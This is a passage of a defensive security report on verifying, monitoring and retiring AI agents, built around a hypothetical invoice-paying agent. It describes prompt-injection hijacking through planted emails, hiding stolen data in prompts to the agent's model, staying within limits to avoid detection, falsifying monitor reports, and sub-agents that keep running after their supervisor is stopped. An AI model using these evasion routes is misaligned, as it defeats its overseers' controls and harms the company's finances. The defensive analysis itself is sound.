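The comparison is good evidence for combining file, network and cross-agent data, since each kind alone missed something. It is weaker evidence that AEGIS would beat commercial products, because the researchers wrote the attacks and built the rival defences themselves. When they switched off any one of four special checks, AEGIS missed exactly one attack, which suggests the attacks and checks were designed to match. One of those checks, which is off by default, searches for known wording in planted instructions. Without it, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks in the simulated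 version of the test.

AEGIS raised no alarms during six normal jobs with 42 actions between them, but 42 actions are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If *p* is the true false alarm rate and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no alarms is (1 − *p*)^42. This is still 5% when *p* is about 6.9%, so the result is compatible with a rate of nearly 7%. In the example of a million actions a day, that would mean almost 70,000 false alarms daily. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 normal actions without an alarm. Actions within one job also resemble one another, so these 42 are weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

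The false alarm rate depends mainly on the profile. AEGIS raises a false alarm when a job needs something the profile's author forgot to permit. A company could find many of these omissions by first running the agent in a test environment.

AEGIS also relies on the kernel and the collector. An intruder who used a flaw like Copy Fail to take over the machine could make the collector sign reports of perfect behaviour.

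### Whether staying within limits is authentication

Li and colleagues call their method "behavioral attestation", which is reasonable because AEGIS produces signed evidence that another party appraises. It is more doubtful that the method also authenticates the agent.

Network behaviour is arguably evidence of who controls an agent. Behavioural checks on people are meant to show whether the person who logged in is still in control. A hijacked agent is in a sense under someone else's control, even though its key is the same. If the agent suddenly breaks its limits, the bank has good reason to doubt that the company is still directing it.

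Whether an agent obeys behavioural constraints does not establish whether it is genuine. Any number of agents can obey the same limits, including a thief's copy that pays only approved suppliers, and the genuine agent might break a limit because an accountant sent it an unusual request. It therefore seems better to use behavioural constraints to enforce authorization and monitor conduct, and to use keys to identify the caller.

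The evidence is also lopsided. Suppose a hijacked agent breaks a limit within an hour in three cases out of four, while a normal agent does so in one hour out of 1,000. A violation multiplies the odds of hijacking by 750, but a quiet hour only divides them by about four. A service can learn a lot from a violation and rather little from good behaviour. (The section on keeping a trust decision current discusses how to combine such evidence with other checks and how to respond to it.)

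### Theft through permitted connections

The agent's connection to its own model is often the hardest traffic to judge, because the company has to permit it, TLS encrypts it, and it regularly carries large amounts of text. Li and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent can hide stolen data in its prompts. If the invoice agent sends 20 kilobytes to the model for each of 300 invoices, it uses 6 of its 10 megabytes a day. The remaining 4 megabytes could hold the bank details of 40,000 suppliers, at 100 bytes each.

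A monitor on the machine can reduce this risk because it records which files the agent reads before TLS encrypts anything. An agent that opens the payroll folder has broken a limit, whatever it does with the data afterwards. The monitor doesn't help with data the agent needs for its job, such as the supplier list. For that data, the company can route model traffic through its own proxy, which can read the prompts.

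An attacker who gets the agent to send data to the model's host still needs a way to retrieve it. One way is to have the agent send the data under the attacker's own account with that host. The proxy can also prevent this by removing any key it finds in a request and adding the company's key, so that the data stays in the company's account.

An attacker can also avoid detection by staying within every limit. The planted email that changes a supplier's bank account leads to a payment of ordinary size, at an ordinary time, through the usual bank. Network data can't reveal the fraud, and reading the content may not either. When attackers changed only what the agent sent to its tools, one of Zavrak's content-based classifiers caught 37% of the sessions.

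Limits are useful even when nobody detects the attack. If a company caps an agent's payments at 50,000 euros a day, a hijacking that goes unnoticed for three days can cost at most 150,000 euros. Allowing the agent to pay only accounts on an approved list would stop the theft altogether, as long as the agent can't edit the list. Checking payments against the list requires their details, so the payment proxy or the bank should enforce this rule rather than a network monitor.

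### Work that changes

Many agents behave differently from day to day for good reasons. In Kang and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's agent received the same instructions on all 30 visits but took roughly 700 seconds on 7 of them, far longer than on the others. A new model, a new tool or the end of the financial year could change the invoice agent's traffic much more. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists distinguishing malicious changes from legitimate adaptation as an unsolved problem in agent security, and notes that calibrating such detectors requires realistic examples of both.

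A company can avoid some false alarms by tying each baseline to a version of the agent manifest and collecting a new baseline after every approved change. During collection, the detector has little to compare against, and if someone hijacks the agent then, the attack becomes part of the new baseline. Written limits work better here because they change only when a person changes them.

Limits on network destinations suit some agents much better than others. The invoice agent needs only three destinations, so a list of permitted addresses restricts it severely. A research agent may need to open any website, so its list would have to permit every website and would restrict nothing. The company can instead limit what data the research agent can access. If the agent can't read any confidential files, it matters much less which websites it visits.

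### Privacy

Anyone on the path between a user and an agent, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can make the same measurements as a security team. Zhang and colleagues presented AgentPrint as a warning about this. They tried to infer people's occupations, in 12 broad groups, from the agents those people preferred, since someone who regularly uses a medical diagnosis agent is probably a doctor or a patient. For 49 real participants, the top three guesses included the right group 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers worked from lists of preferred agents instead of recorded traffic, so an eavesdropper would first have to identify the agents correctly.

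Model providers can make eavesdropping harder by adding meaningless data to packets, sending text in larger batches or inserting dummy packets. These measures use more bandwidth or delay answers. Hiding packet sizes alone would not be enough. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature related to size or volume, their classifier still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

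Disguising traffic from outsiders in this way wouldn't interfere much with a company's checks on its own agents, because a monitor on the agent's machine can record destinations, files and programs without relying on packet patterns.

Reading the content of an agent's calls is more intrusive, but Zavrak's results suggest that a company that avoids it will miss many attacks. Inspection seems easy to justify for an agent that handles only supplier invoices, and harder for an assistant that reads an employee's private messages. For the assistant, the company could run the inspection on the employee's own machine and report only violations. A bank needs even less information, because a signed statement that the invoice agent stayed within its limits can omit the files it read and the addresses it contacted.

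## Keeping a trust decision current

Whatever evidence the bank accepts about the invoice agent starts to age at once. The agent may read a malicious email a minute later. Continuous authentication is supposed to solve this by repeating the checks, but people use the word "continuous" for four different schedules:

| Schedule | Example for the invoice agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At each request | The bank verifies the signature on every payment order | A change after the bank has accepted the order |
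| At fixed intervals | A monitor reports the agent's connections every second | A change that someone makes and reverses between two checks |
| At credential renewal | The issuer examines the software before it signs a new certificate | Anything that happens while the current certificate is valid |
| On an event | The company tells the bank that it has found an intruder | Anything that nobody notices or reports |

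Most systems mix these schedules. A product sold as continuous may check an agent's key 300 times in a morning and its software only once, so a buyer should ask how often it repeats each check.

### How long a compromised agent keeps its access

Suppose the agent's certificate lasts *L* = 60 minutes and the agent renews it every *r* = 30 minutes, as with SPIRE's defaults. An intruder takes over the agent at a random moment, and the issuer detects this at the next renewal and refuses. The current certificate is then *a* minutes old, where *a* is anywhere from 0 to 30, and it keeps working until it expires:

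Exposure = *L* − *a*

Longest exposure = *L* = 60 minutes

Shortest exposure = *L* − *r* = 30 minutes

Average exposure = *L* − *r*/2 = 45 minutes

The refusal comes after 15 minutes on average, but it doesn't cancel the old certificate, which stays valid for another 30 minutes. If the agent makes 300 payments in a four-hour morning, it makes about 56 in 45 minutes, and an intruder could probably send them faster.

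This calculation assumes that the renewal check detects the intruder. If each check succeeds only with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average becomes

*L* − *r*/2 + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*

With *p* = 0.5 the average exposure is 75 minutes, and with *p* = 0.1 it is more than five hours. If a planted email has hijacked the agent and the issuer checks only the agent's software, *p* is 0 and the issuer will keep renewing the certificate indefinitely.

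Expiry does help against a thief who has only a copy of the certificate and private key, since the copy stops working within 60 minutes.

Shorter lifetimes reduce all these figures. A ten-minute certificate renewed every five minutes gives an average exposure of 7.5 minutes, but the issuer must handle six times as many renewals, and an outage of just over five minutes starts to cut agents off. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, which documents its own system, reports that the company tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". That experience comes from people using email and shared documents. Repeated logins don't annoy agents as they do people, so shorter lifetimes may suit agents better, though the reliability problem is the same.

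A monitor that reports problems to the bank can be much faster. Suppose it detects a forbidden connection in half a second, roughly as AEGIS did, the report takes two seconds to reach the bank, and the bank takes half a second to act. The exposure then lasts three seconds instead of 45 minutes. This requires the bank to receive such reports and act on them, and the evidence to reveal the compromise. The evidence would not reveal an ordinary-looking payment to a thief's account, however often the monitor reported.

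### Shared signals

The bank and the company need a common way to send such reports. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains widely used login standards, approved three final specifications for this. It explained that services that rely on another organisation to log users in had no way to receive security updates after the login, although sessions often last days or weeks.

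In introspection, an older method, the bank asks the token's issuer at every request whether the token is still active. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) contrasts this with event-driven systems, in which the issuer and the services notify each other when something changes. Introspection catches a revocation at the next request, but it delays every payment and fails when the issuer is unreachable. Events add almost no delay to a payment, but if one is lost, the bank keeps relying on an outdated decision.

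Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, describe the general system for exchanging events. A transmitter sends them and a receiver acts on them. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The bank, as receiver, asks the company's identity service to open a stream of events, and obtains the public key for verifying them.
2. The company's monitor sees the agent contact a forbidden address and informs the identity service.
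3. The identity service creates an event with the agent's name, the kind of change and the time, and signs it.
4. It pushes the event to the bank, or keeps it until the bank next asks for new events.
5. The bank verifies the signature and finds the agent in its records.
6. The bank applies its own policy. It might end the session, lower the payment limit or do nothing.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event. A transmitter can report that it has revoked a session, that a credential has changed, that a device no longer complies with policy, or that a risk level has moved between low, medium and high. It can also report that a token's contents or the strength of a login has changed, or that a session has started or is still present.

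The profile covers "human or robotic users", but its events mostly suit people and their devices. None is specifically for a changed image digest or agent manifest. The company could report that the agent's server is a non-compliant device or, if the agent's token contains a hash of the manifest, that the token's contents have changed. Olivier, writing for the OpenID Foundation, says the working group is extending both specifications for uses involving agents.

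An event notifies the bank of a change but doesn't oblige it to respond in any particular way. Kasselman and colleagues' draft for AI agents is stricter, requiring a service that learns of a revocation to stop using cached decisions and tokens that are no longer valid. But subscribing to events is optional under the draft, so a bank could comply with it and never learn of the revocation.

Two products that both support CAEP may still be unable to work together. The July draft of *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) requires an implementation to support at least one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials or device compliance. A company that sends only revoked sessions and a bank that handles only device compliance would both conform but have nothing to exchange. Changes in risk level, which seem the best fit for suspicious behaviour,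 are not among the three. The OpenID Foundation scheduled the vote on a final version for 26 September to 10 October (*Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Microsoft has offered a system based on CAEP to all customers of its Entra identity service since January 2022. The system lets a service reject a token before it expires. In Microsoft's example, a user's credentials turn out to have leaked while an app's token still has 75 minutes left. The service blocks the app, and the user has to log in again.

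Although the system is called continuous, its response can be delayed. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that events may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. When an administrator changes an access policy or removes someone from a group, the change may not take effect for up to a day.

Coverage for software is also narrow. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the system applies to workloads only when they call Microsoft Graph, the API for data in Microsoft's cloud services, so it would not protect an invoice agent that calls a bank. It also excludes managed identities, which Azure creates and manages for the software it hosts. Revocation can be triggered by an administrator disabling or deleting the workload's account, or by Microsoft's risk detection.

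Because events can end a session early, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. It says this makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) objects that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good.

A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life. A one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, and a 28-hour token has 840. If a share *q* of thefts leads to an event, which takes 15 minutes to arrive, the average exposure with the long token is about

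15*q* + 840(1 − *q*) minutes

This is less than 30 minutes only if *q* is above 98%. Even if events arrived instantly, *q* would have to exceed 96%. Token theft often leaves no sign, so such a high share seems unlikely. The calculation ignores other protections, such as tying the token to one device. Still, for an agent it seems better to combine events with short token lifetimes than to use events to justify longer ones.

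### Fresh attestation in a long session

The invoice agent may keep one connection to the bank open all day. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025), a draft for the IETF group that is adding attestation to TLS, points out that an agent's model, tools and policies can change during such a connection, so a check made at the start may no longer describe the agent accurately.

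Under the draft, the other side must be able to obtain fresh evidence about the agent and its machine before a high-impact operation, and this evidence must belong to the current connection. The agent should also be able to provide it without a full new TLS handshake. Jiang and Wang add that evidence should expire after a limited time, and that a relevant change should trigger a new check even before it expires.

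The two requirements describe what a protocol should achieve but don't specify its design. Attestation after the handshake, one of the two designs the IETF group is considering, would meet both. The draft expired in May 2026.

Requiring fresh evidence only for high-impact actions limits the delay. A security chip can take more than a second to sign a report, so checking all 300 payments could add more than five minutes each morning. The delay would hardly matter if the bank asked for fresh evidence only when a payment exceeded 10,000 euros or went to a new account. But the bank would then rely on older evidence for small payments, and an intruder could split a large theft into many of them, so the threshold should also take the day's total into account.

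### Approvals that go out of date

Evidence that is current when a payment is approved can be out of date by the time the payment is made. Suppose a company's payment system approves an agent's order at 11:58 and queues it. At noon the company discovers a problem and lowers the agent's limit. At 12:02 another program takes the order from the queue, sees that it was approved, and sends it to the bank.

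Shajari proposes a system called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA) to prevent this. It builds on usage control (UCON), an older model of access control in which a system can reconsider a permission while someone is using it. For example, a video service might stop a film when the viewer's prepaid balance runs out. ACCA uses the evidence that currently supports trusting an agent to determine how much freedom it should have, rather than whether the current use may continue, as in UCON.

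Shajari separates two questions about each piece of evidence *e*. It is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if the present conditions *X* match the ones that it assumed. Evidence counts only if both are true:

Usable(*e*) = Valid(*e*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*)

Suppose the company tested the invoice agent on 1,000 German invoices in March and then bought a firm in Portugal. The test results would still be valid, but they wouldn't cover Portuguese invoices. ACCA could respond by requiring a person to approve payments to Portuguese suppliers until the company had tested the agent on their invoices. The agent's authority can therefore shrink even though the agent hasn't changed, and it can recover once there is new evidence. It can never exceed a ceiling set by the agent's owner.

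Each change in authority also increases a version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. An approved order carries the version number from when it was approved, and a program near the point of payment compares it with the current one. If a queued order has number 41 and the current number is 42, the program refuses it. The agent may ask again, but the system then decides under the new limit. An ordinary signature check would not catch the outdated approval, because its signature is still valid.

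Some changes, such as an accountant withdrawing approval for a single payment, affect only one order. ACCA has an optional second version number for these changes, so the company can require a new decision on that order without cancelling everything else in the queue.

### The trading test

Shajari tested ACCA on an open-source program in which AI agents trade shares through a simulated broker. The owner capped each order at $30,000, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. Shajari then changed the market from normal conditions to conditions under which nobody had evaluated the agent. The model, prompt, tools and credentials stayed the same.

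| Market | Version number | Maximum order | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | $10,000 | Place live orders on its own |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | $1,000 | Propose practice orders for a person to approve |
| Normal again | 3 | $10,000 | Place live orders on its own |

In a separate test, the system approved an order under version 1, but the agent's authority shrank before the order arrived. The program refused the order without contacting the broker. Changing the trading dashboard's colour theme didn't change the version number, so earlier approvals still worked. Under a more tolerant policy, the same unfamiliar market led to a $5,000 limit, and the agent could keep trading live. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the evidence alone doesn't determine the agent's authority.

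These results show that the program follows its rules, but they are weak evidence of how well it would protect a real company. Shajari designed the system and its tests together. The tests supplied each change directly, so they did not measure whether a monitor would have noticed it, and an unnoticed change doesn't alter the version number. The study also did not compare ACCA with other systems for continuous authorization. Shajari, who has patent applications pending in this area, acknowledges these limits and says that version numbers, fresh evidence and repeated decisions are not new in themselves.

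If the company's payment proxy compares the version numbers, the current number could also change in the fraction of a second before the bank accepts the order. To prevent this, the bank would have to compare the numbers and record the payment in a single, indivisible step. The simulated broker did not do this, and a real bank would need a reason to build it. Once the bank has accepted the order, changing the version number can't cancel it.

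### Trust scores and rules

With several kinds of evidence, the bank needs a way to combine them. One option is a trust score. Suppose each check gives a number from 0 to 1, and the bank accepts an agent whose average is at least 0.6. The agent's signature and container are in order, but its network behaviour is highly suspicious:

(1.0 + 1.0 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.7

The bank accepts the agent. It would refuse the agent under a rule that required at least 0.5 on every check. With this average, even a network score of 0 would give 0.67, so the network check could never stop an agent that passed the other two checks, as a hijacked agent would.

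Scores are more useful than this example suggests because they can combine weak evidence. Suppose the invoice agent works at an unusual hour, sends an unusually long prompt and looks up a supplier it has never paid. Each event may be ten times as common in a hijacked agent as in a normal one, which is too little to justify a refusal. If the three are independent, together they multiply the odds of hijacking by 1,000. Separate rules would miss this unless someone had anticipated the combination.

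Rules that require every check to pass can also refuse too much. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 1% of normal requests, the bank refuses

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

of them, or about 29 of the agent's 300 payments each morning. The company would soon press the bank to drop some of the checks.

Rules, however, are easier to explain and harder to get around. A rejected customer can learn which check failed and repair it, but can't learn much from a score of 0.58. An attacker who knows the rule still has to pass every check, whereas an average lets good results on easy checks make up for a bad result on the one that matters. Shajari similarly argues against promoting agents on a single score, because evidence that an agent analyses shares well doesn't show that it should place orders by itself.

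*Fortifying the Agentic Web* leans toward adaptive trust. Its model gives every agent a trust level and every entry in the agent's memory a trust score, and it proposes a "trust-adaptive" environment for running agents. Scoring memory entries seems a good use of adaptive trust, because a note copied from a stranger's email should count for less than one from the company's own records, and there is no simple rule for how much less.

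The bank can use both rules and a score. Rules suit checks with a clear answer, such as whether a signature is valid, an image digest is approved or a payment is within its limit. A score can combine uncertain evidence from the agent's behaviour, as long as a good score never overrides a failed rule.

### Signals that fail together

A score is also misleading if it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is hijacked at any time, and an alarm is 750 times as likely from a hijacked agent as from a normal one. After one alarm:

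Odds of hijacking = (1 / 10,000) × 750 = 0.075, a probability of about 7%

If a second, independent alarm of the same strength goes off, the odds become

(1 / 10,000) × 750 × 750 ≈ 56, a probability of about 98%

But suppose both alarms use the same record of network connections, and the second always sounds when the first does. The second alarm then adds no information, and the probability is still 7%. A bank that multiplied anyway would be almost certain that it had found a hijacked agent, but it would be wrong 13 times out of 14.

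Treating checks as independent when they can fail together can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a file check, a network monitor and a process monitor each miss an intrusion one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If all three depend on the same kernel, an intruder who controls it can falsify the data they all use, and they may all miss the intrusion as often as one time in ten.

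Kasselman and colleagues ask for several independent signals where the risk is high, but they do not say how to establish independence. Shajari warns that separate monitors may share infrastructure, administrators, data or ways of failing. A company can look for such links by listing what each check depends on. A monitor on the agent's machine and the bank's record of payments are probably more independent than two monitors on the same machine. The company can also stage attacks and count how often its checks fail together.

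### Responses between yes and no

Refusing every request after any warning would make the agent useless, and a warning often concerns only part of its work. The company and the bank might agree on responses like these:

| Finding | Response | What restores access |
|---|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Refuse that order | A correctly signed order |
| Evidence that is too old | Allow only small payments to approved accounts | Fresh evidence that matches the approved values |
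| A connection to an unfamiliar address | Hold payments to new accounts | A person reviews the connection |
| An unapproved image digest | Stop all payments and save the logs | A clean container with new keys |

These are temporary measures. (The section on retiring an agent covers permanent withdrawal.)

Lowering the limit on each payment doesn't necessarily reduce the damage from a hijacked agent. With a limit of 1,000 euros per payment, an agent that makes 75 payments an hour can still transfer 75,000 euros in that time, so the bank should lower the daily limit as well.

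An agent's authority should usually increase more slowly than it decreases. If its limit rose again as soon as a suspicious signal disappeared, an attacker could pause briefly and continue, and a signal near the threshold could make the limit rise and fall repeatedly. Shajari suggests waiting before restoring authority and requiring stronger evidence to increase it than to reduce it.

Attackers can also deliberately trigger warnings so that the system restricts a healthy agent, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. For example, a competitor might try to delay the company's payments by sending it invoices with suspicious links. The company can't ignore the warnings, because some may be real, but it can limit its response to the sender of those invoices and require a second kind of evidence before it stops all payments. An altered image digest is much less ambiguous than a suspicious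 link, so it justifies an immediate stop. ACCA currently has one version number for an agent's overall authority, so even a narrow change to that authority cancels every approved order in the queue. Shajari proposes separate numbers for different tasks but has not built them.

### When the verifier is unreachable

If the bank asks for fresh evidence and the verifier doesn't answer, the bank can refuse the payment (failing closed) or allow it (failing open). If it fails closed, a broken verifier stops the company from paying anyone. Failing open is worse against a deliberate attack, because an intruder can disable the check by blocking the connection to the verifier. ACCA fails closed. The program refuses an action if it can't confirm that a version number is current.

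A compromise is to use the last good result for a limited time. If the bank accepts results up to *G* minutes past their normal expiry, an intruder may gain up to *G* extra minutes. The bank can choose *G* for each kind of payment, so it might allow 30 minutes for small payments to approved suppliers and none for payments to new accounts.

Sometimes a user connects to Microsoft Entra from a permitted network address but to the service from a different one, often because the company's network sends traffic along two routes. By default, Entra then issues a one-hour token that suspends the service's address check so that people can keep working. Administrators with stable networks can choose a strict mode without this exception. The default seems reasonable for office documents, but an agent that makes payments usually runs on a server with a known address, so the strict mode would suit it better.

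Lost events are harder to notice than a verifier that doesn't answer. A bank that receives no warnings can't tell whether all is well or the stream has broken. The CAEP interoperability profile therefore requires transmitters to send a test event when a receiver asks for one. If the bank asks every minute and a test event fails to arrive, it knows the stream may have broken and can switch to introspection or reduce the agent's limits. The events are signed, so an attacker between the company and the bank can block them but can't forge them.

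### The checking system as a target

An intruder who controls the verifier can issue false results that approve an altered agent, or false warnings that stop every agent in the company. Signatures don't prevent this, because the verifier signs them with its real key.

Using several verifiers reduces the risk, but the effect depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently:

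| Arrangement | Time without a decision per year | Verifiers an attacker must control to approve a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 8.8 hours | 1 |
| Two, and both must approve | 17.5 hours | 2 |
| Two, and either may approve | 32 seconds | 1 |
| Three, and any two must approve | 95 seconds | 2 |

Requiring two approvals out of three gives nearly the best availability and still withstands an attacker taking over one verifier. These figures also assume that the verifiers are independent. Three copies of the same software, run by the same administrator in the same data centre, could all fail in one outage, and a thief with that administrator's password could control all of them. The company could use a different operator for each verifier, but it would pay for three services and have to keep the approved measurements identical in each. A mismatch after a routine update could stop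 the invoice agent.

For a company with one invoice agent, this is probably too much. The daily cap and the list of approved accounts are a simpler safeguard, if the bank enforces them and requires a person's approval for any change. They don't depend on evidence about the agent, so they still apply when the verifier is down or an attacker controls it.

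## Retiring an agent

Suppose the company buys a newer product to pay its invoices and has no further use for the old agent. Retirement is the permanent withdrawal of an agent, after which no service accepts its requests and nobody can start it again under its old identity. An agent can also lose access in ways that fall short of retirement:

| Event | What ends | How the agent can return |
|---|---|---|
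| Expiry | One credential, at a time set in advance | It obtains a new credential |
| Suspension | Its access, for the time being | Someone lifts the suspension |
| Revocation | A credential or permission, before it expires | It obtains a new one, if it is still registered |
| Retirement | Its registration and everything issued under it | It can't; a later copy needs a new registration |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revoking an agent is not enough, because the agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, and an attacker could later revive it. The remedy is to delete the identity at the company's central login service, which then signals every connected service to remove the agent from its access lists. Companies already delete departing employees' accounts this way through a standard called SCIM, but its extension to agents is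 experimental.

### What outlasts the container

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running workload and the delegated grant, each with its own lifecycle. Stopping the container therefore ends the workload but leaves the other three in place.

A delegated grant is a person's permission for an agent to use their account. The service that holds the account keeps the grant, so shutting down the agent's servers doesn't remove it. Context.ai, for example, released a suite of AI agents in June 2025 that could act in users' other applications. After an intruder broke into its cloud environment in March 2026, it closed that environment and ended the product. According to its *Security Update* (2026), it learned in April that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens before the closure and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace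 of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the agents "Allow All" permissions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone offered the stolen data for $2 million.

Context.ai doesn't say whether the intruder used the token before or after the product shut down, so cancelling every grant in March might have been too late. But shutting down the servers could not have disabled a copied token.

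Some agents have no credentials of their own to cancel. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's credentials. Deleting such an agent leaves those credentials valid. The employee probably still needs access, so the company may have to replace the credentials rather than just cancel them.

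Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, can also keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that someone terminates while its sub-agents continue unseen, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. A sub-agent might ignore or never receive the signal, so the services it uses should also refuse its requests. This is difficult when agents can issue narrower tokens to one another without contacting the original issuer, because nobody has a complete list of the tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests limiting how many times each token works, so that a token good for five payments can't make a sixth even if the revocation arrives late.

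Cancelling everything below the retired agent would disrupt any other agents that share its sub-agents. For instance, the payroll agent might use the same currency conversion sub-agent as the retired invoice agent. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking only the invoice agent's delegation and leaving the sub-agent active as long as another valid authorization supports it.

An agent's memory also spreads. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists summaries, search indexes, cached plans and shared files among the places to check for copies. *AI Debris* (2026) argues more broadly that a retired system can keep influencing decisions. If the invoice agent wrongly noted that supplier 118 charges no tax, and an accountant copied the note into the company's records, deleting the agent would not correct the records.

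When a company retires an agent, the easiest thing to miss may be work the agent has already handed to another service. Suppose the agent has scheduled a payment for the 30th. On the 20th, the company cancels the agent's task and revokes its token, and the agent's process exits. The bank still pays on the 30th because it accepted the order earlier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a "fence" that, like ACCA's version check, refuses outdated authority at the moment of action. In the paper's tests, a previously scheduled action went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only stopped issuing new authority. It failed when the receiving service also had a fence. The tests used no real providers, so they support the logic but don't show that banks could easily add such a check.

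### Retiring the invoice agent

For a planned retirement, the company could proceed in this order:

1. Block new work. The company turns off the morning job, sends suppliers' mail to a person, and asks the bank to refuse new orders from the agent. The agent can still look up or cancel old ones.
2. Settle or cancel payments in progress. If 12 are outstanding, someone gets a final answer from the bank on each. A payment without an answer stays on the list, since a timeout doesn't show that it failed.
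3. Withdraw the agent's registration. An administrator deletes its SPIRE entry and its account at every authorization server, so that it can't renew any credential.
4. Revoke live credentials and delegated grants. These include the current certificate, the bank's API key in the payment proxy, the accountant's mailbox grant and any sub-agents' tokens. The company then tries the old credentials and confirms that each service refuses them.
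5. Stop the containers and destroy the private keys, after copying the logs to storage that the agent can't change.
6. Remove the image digest from the approved list, so that the company's machines refuse to start the image.
7. Preserve the audit record. The company stores the logs with the agent manifest, the image and the public keys, which investigators will need to verify old signatures.
8. Watch for later use. The agent's name stays on a list of retired identities, and any request under that name raises an alarm.

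The fourth step depends on knowing what the agent had access to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an agent's tools, memory stores and right to create sub-agents when the company registers it. The same record can later serve as a checklist for retiring the agent.

Changing the order causes different problems:

| Change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
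| Revoke credentials before settling payments | The agent can't find out whether a payment succeeded, and someone may pay the invoice again |
| Revoke credentials before withdrawing the registration | The agent obtains a new certificate and carries on |
| Destroy keys before revoking credentials | A thief's copy still works, but the company can no longer use the key to test whether services refuse it |
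| Remove the image first | Running containers continue, but one that crashes can't restart to finish its payments |
| Delete containers before saving logs | The company loses evidence about any payment it can't explain |

If the company suspects that an intruder controls the agent, it should save what evidence it can, immediately withdraw the registration and revoke the credentials, and then sort out unfinished payments with the bank by hand. Waiting for payments to settle first would give the intruder time to steal. Zhu and Wang use a similar order: they first stop new authority, then install fences, and finally account for whatever got through earlier.

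The company and the bank should also agree in advance on how to treat those earlier payments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contract under which the document that revokes an agent's authority also determines the legal status of its past acts and any later attempts to act. Revoking the authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, whether or not the agent cooperated. This would settle the legal position between the parties, but a bank that hasn't received notice of the revocation may still accept a sub-agent's token.

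### Leftover credentials in practice

Few companies have a routine for any of this. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of respondents reviewed their agents' permissions, while only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. The survey collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2026) discloses that Token Security, which sells products for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

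The sponsor benefits from alarming answers, and the people who chose to respond may not represent companies in general. Still, the gap between reviewing permissions and retiring agents is harder to attribute to the sponsor, because the same people answered both questions. The survey measured procedures and confidence, not how many retired agents still have working credentials.

Older kinds of software have the same problem. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks, put improper offboarding first in its 2025 list for non-human identities. Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* explains that the entry covers service accounts and keys that stay valid after their application has closed or their owner has left.

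In October 2023, intruders at Okta stole a large number of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced most of them but left one token and three service accounts unchanged because it mistakenly believed that nobody was using them. Even if that had been true, cancelling them would have disrupted nothing. In November, the attackers used them to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* cites the breach as a case of credentials that the company should have decommissioned.

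### What the company can prove

The bank may want proof that the old agent is gone. If the agent's private key was in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing its keys, the module can delete the key and sign a statement that it has done so. This is good evidence if the key originated inside the module, nobody could export or back it up, the firmware works as the maker claims, and the module's own signing key is safe. The bank should ask for evidence of the first two conditions when the company registers the agent, because it can't get that evidence from a deleted key.

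Destroying a key takes more care with a TPM. It often stores keys outside the chip in encrypted form and loads them when needed, so removing a key from the chip's memory doesn't destroy it. Clearing the chip makes the encrypted keys useless by replacing the secret that protects them, but it can also destroy keys that other programs on the machine need.

If the company has always encrypted the agent's saved memory with one key, destroying every copy of that key makes all of it unreadable, even in forgotten backups. Anything that someone copied after the agent decrypted it remains readable.

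Nobody can prove that no copy of the agent exists. If a thief had the image and instructions on a disk in a drawer, every log, inventory and network record would look the same as if the disk didn't exist. A company can prove only that it searched certain places. Zhu and Wang therefore allow a shutdown to end in the verdict "indeterminate" when a service can't supply the necessary evidence.

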